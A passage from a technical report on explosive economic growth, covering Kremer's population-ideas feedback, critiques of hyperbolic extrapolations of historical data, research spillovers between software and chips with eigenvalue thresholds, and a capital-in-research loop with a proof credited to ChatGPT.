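| 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.03% | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The shortfall after 1300 reflects the Black Death. The fit is impressive, but it depends mostly on the few points with large populations and fast growth, all of which come from the last two centuries.

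Kremer's other test uses geography. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further, and by 1500 they had. The Old World supported about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.03. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the odds of this exact ranking at 1 in 120 if population made no difference.

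But five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. Kremer acknowledges that land quality varied. The model also predicts only about a sixth of the estimated population density of the Americas when Kremer sets its parameters to match the Old World.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

In the fuller version of Kremer's model, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so income per person rises above subsistence. At low incomes, people respond to extra income by having more children. At higher incomes they have fewer, because their time is worth more and schooling each child costs more. Economists call this shift the demographic transition.

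According to Davidson, extra output in the leading economies stopped producing extra people around 1880. This change came later elsewhere. Worldwide, women had an average of about five children in the early 1950s and two and a half by the late 2010s.

Once higher output no longer led to a larger workforce, only capital and technology were left in the loop, and together they were too weak to keep growth accelerating. Since about 1900, income per person in the richest economies has grown at a roughly steady rate, as semi-endogenous models predict. Erdil and Besiroglu count it in these models' favour that they explain both the earlier acceleration and its end. The same models predict that growth would accelerate again if machines could replace people in the loop.

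Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person barely changed. Semi-endogenous theory can explain this steadiness only if something else, such as the rising share of people who do research, made up for slower population growth.

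### Two ways to extrapolate the record

People outside economics have also noticed the acceleration. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two fellow engineers fitted a hyperbola to world population and calculated, presumably in jest, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Roodman fitted a similar equation to gross world product. The growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power B, minus a small allowance for depreciation, and random shocks hit the economy at every moment. These shocks can have lasting effects. An epidemic, for example, might delay an invention and everything that depends on it. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so doubling output raises the growth rate by about 46%. In the fitted model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that this never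 happens is about 1 in 10^69.

Like Ord, Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out. One possible omission is natural resources. When Roodman simulated an economy that uses up resources, output accelerated as before and then collapsed to zero. Roodman concludes that the world economy may be less stable, in either direction, than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

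The model underpredicted growth in the 19th century and has increasingly overpredicted it since 1960. Because it has only one variable, it can't distinguish population growth from rising income per person, so it can't represent the demographic transition. The same equation fitted to population alone gives a median explosion date of 2175.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes economic history as a few eras of steady exponential growth. In Hanson's preferred version, the hunter-gatherer economy doubled every 224,000 years. Under farming, which became dominant around 4900 BC, output doubled every 909 years, and industry has an underlying doubling time of about 6 years. The world economy has never doubled that fast because, in this version, the change from farming to industry is still under way.

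Hanson's model of growth eras fits the data with an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for a hyperbola. But it has eight adjustable numbers, several more than a hyperbola, so it should fit more closely. Roodman objects that Hanson's equation has no mechanism. Taken literally, it means that the seeds of industry were already growing two million years ago and became visible only recently.

The choice between these models also does not settle whether growth will accelerate again. Hanson calculates that if a new era sped up growth by as much as farming or industry did, the economy would double every week or two.

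### How much the early data can bear

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the historical record gives little support to a long hyperbolic trend. On this view, growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but the evidence can't show that it had been speeding up steadily for thousands of years before.

The most damaging point is that the data are poorly sourced. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Output figures are even weaker, because they are the product of uncertain population and income estimates. Roodman assumed an income of $400 a year per person for 10,000 BC and earlier, and filled gaps before 1500 by letting income rise and fall with population. As a result, income falls in Roodman's series after the Black Death, although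 historians think it rose in Europe.

Different datasets aren't independent checks either. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on the same atlas of population history that Kremer used, and that the economist Brad De Long based an output series on Kremer's figures.

In Kremer's data, the early acceleration in population growth depends on the estimate of population in year 1. Kremer uses 170 million, which implies that growth doubled from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and year 1 to 0.073% a year between year 1 and 1600. His appendix also lists an estimate of 300 million. If that is right, growth slowed from 0.043% a year before year 1 to 0.037% after it.

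Roodman tested whether errors in the data matter by raising or lowering all the early figures by their margins of uncertainty. The median projected date of the explosion stayed between 2043 and 2050. But this test shifts all the figures in the same direction, so it doesn't cover errors that affect one period but not the next, which could create or hide an acceleration.

Garfinkel fitted an equation like Roodman's to population data from before 1700 only and got an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes steady exponential growth. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko likewise finds that population grew exponentially, doubling roughly every 2,000 years, until it became hyperbolic around 1700. Garfinkel also found that Kremer's model may no longer produce hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters is estimated from recent data. The model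 also narrowly failed to produce it above, with r at 0.32.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in full proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1), when any B above 0 is enough for a singularity. Garfinkel accepted this. The interval of −0.2 to 0.5 includes values that imply considerable acceleration, so the early data neither confirm nor refute the loop. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to Garfinkel that discarding the unreliable figures removes only one piece of evidence. He said that growth accelerated over most of the period since 1500, where the data are better, and that a continuous model explains this with fewer assumptions than a series of jumps. Garfinkel answered that a one-off transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same.

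### Explanations of the Industrial Revolution without the loop

Most economic historians whom Garfinkel read favour such a transition. Robert Allen, for instance, argues that growing trade raised wages in England, where coal was unusually cheap, so it paid to invent machines that replaced expensive workers with cheap energy. Once those inventions had made further research worthwhile, growth could sustain itself and spread to other countries. This account attributes the transition to a stronger incentive to invent and an energy supply that no longer depended on plants, animals, wind and water, and gives population no special part.

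The geography of invention also fits poorly with the population loop. Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions, while China, with about 30 times as many people, made little technological progress in the same period. Much of China's earlier growth came from new crops and newly cleared land, but Kremer's model would wrongly attribute it to invention.

Kremer had anticipated part of this objection. Because ideas cross borders, the model links invention to the total population of all the societies in contact with one another, so it doesn't imply that a populous country must grow faster than its neighbours. Kremer also expected institutions to make some countries much more inventive than others. This explains how the breakthrough could come from a small country, but it means that something other than population determined where, and perhaps when, it came. Random shocks could have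 changed the timing greatly. In about a quarter of the runs of Roodman's model that start in 10,000 BCE, growth takes off before year 1.

The economic historian Anton Howes suggested that earlier invention may have left little trace because nearly all of the economy was agriculture. Even a great advance in manufacturing in 1300, for example, would hardly have changed total output. On this view, inventors could have been getting steadily more productive for centuries before this appeared in the output figures.

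Some economists doubt that technology grows exponentially even between the jumps. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, so its percentage growth slowly declines. Philippon's model suggests that the distant past had long periods of such growth, each with a different yearly amount. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reach the same conclusion about additive growth using different statistical methods. If they are right, the history of productivity looks more like Garfinkel's transitions than a smooth hyperbola.

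All sides agree that growth has accelerated enormously. On Roodman's figures, annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The population loop could explain this pattern, but so could a few separate transitions with their own causes, and the historical record isn't enough to distinguish between them. Garfinkel doesn't think that separate transitions would make another acceleration unlikely, and suggests that someone who knew only that the growth rate had jumped twice before should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%.

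## How do spillovers between research fields offset diminishing returns?

Progress in one field can keep another from slowing down as new ideas in that second field get harder to find. When two fields help each other in this way, the feedback loop can speed up growth if the spillovers are strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns in both.

### Software and chips

Software research and chip research benefit each other. Better chips let software researchers run larger experiments in less time, and better software helps engineers design chips, which now contain billions of transistors, too many to arrange by hand.

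A recent example is AlphaChip, a machine-learning system from Google DeepMind that decides where to put the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory. Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts. Google says it has since used the system on several generations of its AI chips.

Engineers have used the system on real chips, but other researchers dispute how much it adds. A group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt it in 2023 and found that older optimisation methods and commercial design software often did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that the group had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. Even a clear advantage over other tools would not show how large the spillover from software to chips is, because placing blocks is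 only one step in chip research.

To put the loop into equations, let S be the level of software and C the level of chip technology. Each field follows the law of idea production from the section on research, with one extra term for the other field's technology:

new software ideas per year = R_S^λ · S^(1−β_S) · C^(ϕ_S)

new chip ideas per year = R_C^λ · C^(1−β_C) · S^(ϕ_C)

R_S and R_C are the research efforts in the two fields. The spillover ϕ_S is the exponent with which chip technology raises the output of software research, and ϕ_C is the exponent for the effect of software technology on chip research. If ϕ_S is 0.4, doubling chip technology lets the same software researchers find 32% more ideas a year.

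In these equations, software serves as a better tool for human researchers. A later section covers the further spillovers that arise once AI does some of the research itself.

### When spillovers outweigh diminishing returns

Suppose chip technology improves once by 1%. Software researchers then find ϕ_S% more ideas a year, so software improves faster than it otherwise would. New software ideas get harder to find as software improves, and these diminishing returns end the extra growth once software is (ϕ_S/β_S)% better than it would have been.

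The better software in turn helps chip researchers. By the same reasoning, chip technology ends up higher by ϕ_C/β_C times the rise in software. One trip around the loop therefore turns the original 1% into

(ϕ_S · ϕ_C) / (β_S · β_C) %

If a 1% improvement in one field returns as less than 1% after passing through the other, each trip around the loop adds less than the one before, and the total stays finite. If it returns as more than 1%, each trip adds more. Growth becomes explosive when the product of the two spillovers exceeds the product of the two β values. A strong spillover can make up for a weak one, but if either is zero, there is no loop.

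Balanced growth gives the same condition. On such a path, the forces that raise research output must exactly offset diminishing returns in each field. If research effort grows at rate g_R in both fields, then

β_S · g_S = λ · g_R + ϕ_S · g_C

β_C · g_C = λ · g_R + ϕ_C · g_S

where g_S and g_C are the growth rates of software and chip technology. The solution is

g_S = λ · g_R · (β_C + ϕ_S) / (β_S · β_C − ϕ_S · ϕ_C)

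g_C = λ · g_R · (β_S + ϕ_C) / (β_S · β_C − ϕ_S · ϕ_C)

As the product of the spillovers approaches the product of the β values, the denominator shrinks towards zero and both growth rates rise without limit. Beyond that point the formula gives negative growth rates, which are impossible when research only adds ideas, so no balanced path exists.

This example uses a β of 1 for software and 0.2 for chips, so their product is 0.2. It sets λ to 1 and has research effort growing by 1% a year in both fields. A later section discusses where such β values come from. The table shows long-run growth rates when both spillovers are the same size.

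| Each spillover | Product of spillovers | Software growth | Chip growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 15% | 35% |
| 0.44 | 0.19 | 100% | 225% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | no balanced path | no balanced path |

Spillovers of 0.2 raise growth only modestly, but spillovers of 0.4 multiply software growth by 15 and chip growth by 7. Near the threshold, raising a spillover by a few hundredths turns moderate growth into explosive growth.

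The table gives the growth rates that the two fields approach in the long run, but they approach them very slowly because effort grows so slowly. Suppose that software is growing at 1% and chips at 5% when spillovers of 0.4 first appear. After 50 years, software grows at 2.3% and chips at 6.5%. The rates reach 3.8% and 9.1% after a century, and only about 11% and 25% after three centuries.

With spillovers of 0.5, the fields are growing at 2.9% and 7.2% a year after 50 years, which an observer could easily mistake for the path that ends in balanced growth. After a century the rates are 6.2% and 13.3%, and the equations reach infinity after a little less than 220 years. If effort grew by 4% a year instead, and the fields started at the matching rates of 4% and 20%, everything would happen four times as fast, and the singularity would come after about 54 years. The threshold determines whether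 the equations have a singularity, but the date depends on how fast the fields are already growing and how far the spillovers exceed the threshold.

### From two fields to many

Research has far more than two fields, and spillovers can pass through several of them before returning to the field where they began. Davidson and colleagues account for all these routes by modeling research as a network of fields and deriving one condition for the whole network.

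The condition uses a matrix, which is a table of numbers with a row for each field that receives spillovers and a column for each field that sends them. Each entry is the spillover ϕ divided by the β of the receiving field. It gives the percentage by which the receiving field eventually improves when the sending field improves by 1%. In the example with both spillovers at 0.4, the matrix is

| | From software | From chips |
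|---|---|---|
| Into software | 0 | 0.4 |
| Into chips | 2 | 0 |

Equal spillovers help chips much more than software because chip ideas get harder to find more slowly than software ideas do. The diagonal of the spillover matrix is zero because each field's β already includes its effect on its own research.

Multiplying a set of improvements by the matrix gives the next round of improvements, which those set off in other fields. Long-run growth is the sum of all the rounds. For software and chips, it builds up as follows:

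| Source of growth | Software | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Each field's own research effort | 1% | 5% |
| First round of spillovers | 2% | 2% |
| Second round | 0.8% | 4% |
| Third round | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Fourth round | 0.64% | 3.2% |
| All rounds together | 15% | 35% |

In the first round, for example, chip growth of 5% adds 0.4 × 5%, or 2%, to software growth. Every second round is 0.8 times as large as the one two rows above it, so the sum is finite. If M is the matrix and I is the identity matrix, which leaves growth rates unchanged, the sum is

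I + M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)^(−1)

Economists call this the Leontief inverse, after Wassily Leontief, who used it to calculate how much steel, coal and other goods an economy must produce, directly and indirectly, to deliver a given set of final products. With spillovers of 0.5, round size grows by a factor of 1.25 every two rounds, so the sum is infinite.

The largest eigenvalue of the matrix determines whether the sum is finite. It is the factor by which each further round eventually multiplies the improvements, averaged over the ups and downs between fields. For software and chips it is the square root of the gain from a full trip, because a trip takes two rounds. It equals 0.89 with spillovers of 0.4 and 1.12 with spillovers of 0.5. The outcome then depends on how this number compares with 1:

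| Largest eigenvalue | Constant research effort | Steadily growing research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Growth fades | Balanced growth |
| Exactly 1 | Steady exponential growth | Growth rates rise forever but stay finite |
| Above 1 | Singularity | Singularity |

The table applies when every field has a β above 0 and affects every other field, directly or through intermediate fields. One-way spillovers do not count towards the threshold. If chips helped software but software did not help chips, software in the example would grow at 3% instead of 1%, but chips would still grow at 5%.

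### Why the eigenvalue decides the outcome

The proof begins with a mix of growth rates that exists in any such network, at which the spillovers into each field are the same multiple of what that field needs to offset its diminishing returns. Each network has only one such mix, and the multiple is the largest eigenvalue. With spillovers of 0.5, the mix is 1% software growth for every 2.24% of chip growth. If software grows 1% a year, diminishing returns reduce the yield of software research by 1% each year, and better chips raise it by 1.12%. Diminishing returns reduce the yield of chip research by 0.45%, and better software raises it by 0.5%, so the multiple is about 1.12 in both fields.

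Suppose every field is growing at least as fast as in some scaled version of this mix. The slowest field relative to the mix still receives at least 1.12 times what it needs to maintain its growth rate, so its growth rate rises. The scaled mix is therefore a floor that no field can fall below, and the floor keeps rising. If all growth rates double, the surplus doubles too, so growth rates rise faster the higher they already are. The result is a singularity, as in the one-variable feedback equation with a negative β. Growing research effort can only make the singularity arrive sooner.

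When the eigenvalue is below 1, the same argument shows that growth has a ceiling. Spillovers alone are too small to sustain the field growing fastest relative to the mix. Rising research effort can fill the gap while growth is slow, but the gap widens as growth speeds up, and beyond some rate the field must slow down. Growth rates then settle at the values given by the Leontief inverse.

Many weak spillovers can cross the threshold together. If eleven fields each have a β of 3 and a spillover of 0.35 into each of the others, every field receives spillovers totaling 3.5, so the network's eigenvalue is 3.5/3, or 1.17. Any two of these fields alone would have an eigenvalue of only 0.12. Evidence that each spillover is small therefore does not rule out an explosion.

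### What earlier network models assumed

Economists modelled research networks before Davidson and colleagues did, but to study questions other than explosive growth. Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, ask how a country should divide a fixed number of researchers among fields. They find that a patient government should favour fields that help many others, and estimate that the best allocation would benefit Americans as much as an 8% rise in consumption.

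They also need a Leontief inverse to add up the benefits that research in one field eventually brings to all the others. In their version, each further round of spillovers counts for less because people value distant benefits less than immediate ones.

Liu and Ma assume that the exponents on existing knowledge, including a field's own, add up to exactly 1 in every field, which economists call constant returns. If knowledge doubles in all fields, the same number of researchers then produces twice as many innovations, just enough to keep every field growing at the same percentage rate. In the terms used here, the spillovers into each field add up to exactly its β, so the largest eigenvalue is 1 whatever the pattern of links. A fixed number of researchers therefore produces what Liu and Ma call "sustained and nonexplosive growth", as in Romer's model.

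Liu and Ma's data cannot test this assumption, because citation shares show where spillovers come from but not how strong they are in total. The data cover more than 36 million patents, and Liu and Ma measure the network by the share of each field's citations that go to each other field. These shares always add up to 1. If software patents made 30% of their citations to chip patents, the share would be 30% whether a doubling of chip technology raised software researchers' output by 50% or by 1%.

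They also consider versions in which the exponents do not sum to 1, or in which ideas get harder to find, so that long-run growth depends on growth in the number of researchers. But in their model a field's growth rate depends on the logarithm of its research output, so even an eigenvalue above 1 would produce only a Type I explosion, not a singularity.

Medical science, computing and basic electrical components (a class that includes semiconductors) are the three most central of the 131 technology classes in the citation network. Nearly all fields cite these three, but they rarely cite fields at the edge of the network. Much of the citation flow therefore runs one way and adds nothing to feedback between fields. Strong feedback loops are more likely among the central fields, which include computing and semiconductors. The citation pattern is stable, with a correlation above 0.8 between networks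 three decades apart.

In *Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries*, Ngai and Samaniego (2008) try to explain why productivity grows much faster in some industries than in others. They define an industry's "receptivity" as the exponent on all the existing knowledge its researchers use, which corresponds to 1−β in a single field. They conclude from patent citations that spillovers are relatively weak between industries but strong between firms in the same industry.

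Their model is semi-endogenous, like Jones's, and does not have constant returns. They study only balanced growth, because US GDP has grown at a stable rate for over a century. A network above the threshold has no balanced growth path, so this choice rules out an explosion. Liu and Ma's assumption also rules one out, but for a different reason.

Weak spillovers between industries seem to count against a strong technological loop, but much depends on how the industries are defined. If chips and the software for designing them belong to one industry, their effects on each other count as spillovers within it and are included in that industry's β.

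*Technology networks* (2017), another study of patents, also finds that links between broad sections of technology can be about as numerous as links within them. It studies autocatalytic sets, which are groups of technologies in which each member draws on at least one other member. The eigenvalue condition is about these loops. But like a citation share, a count of links does not measure how strong the links are.

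### How strong are the spillovers?

The weakest part of the case for a technological explosion is the evidence for the size of ϕ. The network condition is a theorem, and economists have estimated β for many fields, but there is little direct evidence on how much progress in one field raises the productivity of research in another.

Liu and Ma offer some of the best evidence of spillovers between research fields. Using US data on 95 sectors, they relate each sector's new patents to the patents filed over the previous ten years by the sectors it cites, controlling for the sector's own research spending. A 1% increase in their measure of this outside knowledge is associated with about 0.56% more patents. In a sample that covers many countries, the figure is only 0.16%, perhaps because knowledge crosses borders less easily.

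Such a correlation could have another cause. A boom in demand for computers, for example, might raise patenting in both chips and software, even if researchers in the two fields learned nothing from each other. Liu and Ma make several checks for this. If a common cause were at work, patents in the sectors that cite a given sector should predict its output as well as patents in the sectors it cites. They do not, as the estimate for the citing sectors is −0.11 and not statistically different from zero, although the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.4 to 0.2.

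Another check uses changes in how US states tax research. States make these changes at different times, so research becomes cheaper in some sectors than in others for reasons unrelated to new ideas. Liu and Ma use only the part of outside knowledge that these changes explain, and get an estimate of 0.58 for the United States. This is good evidence that spillovers are real, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 1.1, and the threshold of 0.45 in the software and chips example is well inside that range.

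The estimate also differs from ϕ because it describes how many patents a sector files, not how much its products improve. A sector could file more patents that each improve its technology less. The estimate combines the effects of all outside sectors, so even an exact value would not show how much software alone helps chip research, or the reverse.

Spillovers can also change over time, so it is risky to rely on old estimates. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) estimates how propositional knowledge (how nature works) affected innovation in prescriptive knowledge (how to make things) before and during early industrialisation. The estimated effect was negative or indistinguishable from zero in every period from 1660 to 1739, then rose to 0.12 in 1740–1759 and 0.15 in 1760–1779. Applied physics, astronomy and chemistry all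 contributed, while mathematics did not. These figures come from an index of spillovers and are not values of ϕ either, but they suggest that a link between two bodies of knowledge can go from absent to significant within a few decades.

Estimates of β may be too low. Economists often obtain them by comparing growth in research effort with growth in technology, which attributes all progress in a field to its own researchers. If other fields contributed to that progress, ideas were getting harder to find faster than the estimate suggests.

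In the software and chip example, suppose economists observed effort growing by 1% a year, software by 1% and chips by 5%, and inferred β values of 1 and 0.2 without accounting for spillovers. If there were in fact spillovers of 0.5, the equations for balanced growth would give true β values of 3.5 for software and 0.3 for chips. Their product is 1.05, about four times the product of the spillovers, 0.25, so there would be no explosion. Combining spillovers of 0.5 with the original β values would count the same progress twice.

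The point holds for any number of fields. If fields grew steadily while their research effort was rising, the extra effort accounts for some of the growth in each of them, and spillovers offset only part of the diminishing returns. The largest eigenvalue must then have been below 1. This is true of the US economy as a whole, and the estimate of about 3 for its overall β already includes the spillovers between its research fields. The technological loop can therefore cause an explosion only if spillovers become stronger than they were when economists measured β, or if new ones appear. A tool like AlphaChip strengthens spillovers only if it helps chip designers more than earlier generations of design software helped earlier designers.

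## How does output that pays for research close a second loop?

Research can drive further research through the economy as well as through spillovers between fields. Better technology raises output, and if part of the extra output pays for research equipment, researchers can improve technology again. This economic feedback loop differs from the one in the Solow model because it passes through ideas as well as machines. It runs alongside the spillovers, so together the two can push growth past a threshold that neither reaches alone.

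### What a bigger budget buys

More money for research does not always mean more research. Suppose a country always spends 3% of its output on research, and output per person doubles while the population stays the same. The research budget doubles, but wages also roughly double, so the country can hire about as many scientists as before. It can have more equipment, though, because it now produces more machines per person. The economic loop therefore runs through the accumulable factors in research, such as microscopes, laboratories and computers.

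*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of the Diamond Light Source, a large British facility that produces intense X-rays for experiments. After it opened, scientists who worked nearby published more than scientists elsewhere in the country.

To include equipment in the law of idea production, economists add a term for capital:

new ideas per year = K^γ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

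K is the economy's whole capital stock, assuming research always gets the same share of it. The exponent γ measures how much research depends on capital. If γ is 0.1, doubling the capital stock lets the same researchers find about 7% more ideas a year. Peter Howitt and Philippe Aghion had already made capital an input to research in a 1998 growth model.

Since exponents match spending shares in a competitive market, research budgets roughly indicate γ. Besiroglu and colleagues find that US universities spend about 4% of their research money on equipment and software. The share is 7% to 11% in engineering, 14% in chemistry and 15% in physics and materials science. Across scientific and technical fields it is mostly between 3% and 20%, and a separate study of Belgian firms found a share below 15%. A γ of 0.1 is therefore plausible for research as people have done it so far, though universities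 may be a poor guide to company laboratories.

### One trip around the loop

Take the goods production function from earlier sections, Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α), with α = 0.4. Let β be 3.1 and γ be 0.1, and keep the numbers of workers and researchers constant. The loop then works as follows:

1. Technology improves by 1%, so output rises by 1%.
2. People save a constant share of output, so they build more machines, which raise output further. As in the Solow model, this continues until capital is 1/(1−α)%, or 1.67%, higher.
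3. Researchers with 1.67% more equipment find γ times as much, or 0.17%, more ideas a year.
4. New ideas get harder to find as technology improves, and the extra progress ends once technology is 0.17/3.1, or about 0.05%, higher.

The 1% improvement has returned as 0.05%. Multiplying the steps together gives the general formula:

loop gain = γ / [(1−α) · β]

Aghion and colleagues derived this condition in their 2019 chapter. If the gain is above 1, the equations have a singularity. If it is exactly 1, a constant number of researchers produces steady exponential growth. If it is below 1, growth fades unless something outside the loop sustains it.

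Neither diminishing returns in producing goods nor diminishing returns in research is enough to determine the outcome. The table shows the gain for several values of γ when the labour share is 0.6. The right-hand column is for a hypothetical economy in which all ideas are as easy to find as those about computer chips.

| γ | β = 3.1 (US economy) | β = 1 | β = 0.2 (computer chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
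| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.67 | 8.33 |

The loop is weak in the US economy. If we ignore growth in the production workforce, the loop multiplies the long-run growth rate of technology by 1/(1 − gain). For example, if research effort grows by 4% a year and technology would otherwise grow by 1.29% a year, a gain of 0.05 raises technology growth to about 1.36%. Even if machines did all the research (γ = 1), the gain would be only 0.54.

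That last figure seems to contradict a result in the same chapter, where Aghion and colleagues show that full automation of research leads to a singularity, but their result assumes that β is below 1. In their example, people make all the goods without capital, so α is 0 and the gain is 1/β, which would be 0.32 at a β of 3.1. They acknowledge this dependence and note that much of the evidence suggests innovation is getting harder. In their metaphor, AI may solve "a problem with the fishermen" without changing what is in the pond. They add that some of the difficulty might come from the limits of human minds, since each generation of scientists has more to learn before reaching the frontier. An AI that could absorb far more knowledge might not face that limit.

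Their case for a singularity without full automation depends on an equally favourable β. Following Zeira, they interpret α as the share of tasks automated in goods production and γ as the share automated in research. If α, γ and β are all one half, the gain is 2, so growth explodes even though people still do half the tasks in both production and research. With β at 3.1, the same automation gives a gain of only 0.32.

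Besiroglu and colleagues study growth below the threshold, where they assume no explosion occurs. They show that a lasting rise in γ permanently raises long-run growth, provided that the exponent on researchers does not fall by more than γ rises. The one-off increase in research effort described earlier, by contrast, raises growth only for a time. A higher γ makes every later rise in output more useful to research, so ideas, output and investment in equipment all grow faster in what they call a "virtuous cycle".

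They are interested in the question because deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, uses a great deal of computing power. They estimated the research equation from 151 image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2021, and concluded that a competitive industry doing such research would be about five times as capital-intensive as US science and engineering. They calculate that if all American research changed in this way, productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as it has on average over 70 years.

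That is a large extrapolation from two image-recognition tasks. How hard ideas are to find also matters. In one illustration, Besiroglu and colleagues use a value equivalent to a β of about 0.8 in the units used here, far below 3.1. At that value, raising capital's share of research spending from 4% to 20% speeds up long-run growth by about 45%.

### Why the threshold is exactly 1

Following the loop one step at a time suggests where the threshold lies but does not prove it, because investment and research in the model happen continuously and affect each other while both are still adjusting.

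Aghion and colleagues gave the right condition, but their published proof was wrong. They multiplied the growth rates of capital and technology to show that the faster of the two must rise at least as quickly as a certain power of its own level, but the last step made that power too large. In the example where α, γ and β are all one half, their argument implies that capital's growth rate eventually rises at least as fast as K^(1/2). It actually rises with K^(1/6), which is slower but still enough for a singularity.

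Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, writes that this proof was not trivial and that a cleaner one seemed likely to exist. Jones had long used the problem to test AI models. In December 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro answered it with a short proof, which Jones published the following month.

The proof starts from the two equations that describe the economy:

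dK/dt = s · A · K^α · L^(1−α) − δ · K

dA/dt = K^γ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Each variable appears on the right-hand side of its own equation with an exponent that reflects diminishing returns, which makes the feedback between the variables hard to see. ChatGPT removed those terms by tracking k = K^(1−α) and a = A^β instead of K and A, which builds diminishing returns into the units of measurement. If β is 3.1 and research inputs stay constant, for example, technology grows more and more slowly, but A^3.1 rises by the same amount every year.

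In the new variables the equations become

dk/dt = c₁ · a^(1/β) − (1−α) · δ · k

da/dt = c₂ · k^(γ/(1−α))

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants that combine the saving rate, the workforce and the number of researchers. Apart from depreciation, capital growth now depends only on ideas, and growth in ideas depends only on capital. The product of the two exponents is the loop gain.

To finish the proof, leave out depreciation for a moment and write n for 1/β and m for γ/(1−α). ChatGPT's version differentiates the second equation again, but dividing one equation by the other gives the same result more quickly:

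k^m · dk = (c₁/c₂) · a^n · da

Integrating both sides shows that, once both variables are large, k^(m+1) is proportional to a^(n+1). Substituting this into the equation for ideas leaves a single variable:

da/dt ∝ a^(m(n+1)/(m+1))

This equation has the same form as the one-variable feedback equation from the start of the report. Its solution reaches infinity at a finite date only if the exponent is above 1, so m(n+1) must be greater than m+1. This simplifies to mn > 1, which means the loop gain must exceed 1.

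Depreciation does not move the threshold, because it subtracts an amount proportional to k. If the gain is above 1, investment eventually grows faster than k, so depreciation takes a shrinking share of investment. The threshold is the same even if machines wear out so fast that capital always stays at the steady state for the current level of technology. In that case k is proportional to a^n and da/dt is proportional to a^(mn), so a reaches infinity in finite time only if mn is above 1. Depreciation can delay a singularity, because the economy has less capital at every date, but it can't prevent one.

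A singularity can be far away even when the gain is well above 1. In the example where all three parameters are one half and the gain is 2, da/dt is proportional to a^1.5. If there is no depreciation, and technology initially grows by 2% a year and capital by 3%, the ratio the equations tend toward, technology growth takes 100 years to reach 4% and the singularity arrives 200 years from the start.

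The proof also depends on the Cobb-Douglas form, in which enough equipment can always make up for a shortage of researchers. A later section covers the case where it can't.

### Running both loops together

The formula so far treats research as one field. To combine the economic loop with spillovers, add capital to the software and chip equations from the previous section:

new software ideas per year = K^γ · R_S^λ · S^(1−β_S) · C^(ϕ_S)

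new chip ideas per year = K^γ · R_C^λ · C^(1−β_C) · S^(ϕ_C)

Output now depends on both technologies. If each has a weight of one half, a 1% improvement in either raises output by 0.5% before capital adjusts. As before, capital accumulation multiplies this gain by 1/(1−α), to 0.83%. The extra capital then helps researchers in both fields, including the one where the improvement began.

A second matrix records these effects. Its entry for the effect of field j on field i is

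γ · w_j / [(1−α) · β_i]

where w_j is the weight of field j in output. The entry gives the percentage by which field i eventually improves when a 1% improvement in field j raises output and pays for more equipment. Davidson and colleagues show that growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. To test this, add the economic matrix to the spillover matrix and find the largest eigenvalue of the sum. As before, the threshold is 1.

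The combined matrix below uses γ = 0.1, α = 0.4, λ = 1 and 0.4 for both spillovers. As before, β is 1 for software and 0.2 for chips, so the returns to research are 1 and 5.

| | From software | From chips |
|---|---|---|
| Into software | 0 + 0.08 = 0.08 | 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.48 |
| Into chips | 2 + 0.42 = 2.42 | 0 + 0.42 = 0.42 |

The first number in each sum is the spillover, and the second is the effect of extra output. The diagonal is no longer zero, because a better chip now raises output, which pays for more chip research. Most of the economic effect goes through chips, where extra equipment produces five times as much lasting progress as it does in software.

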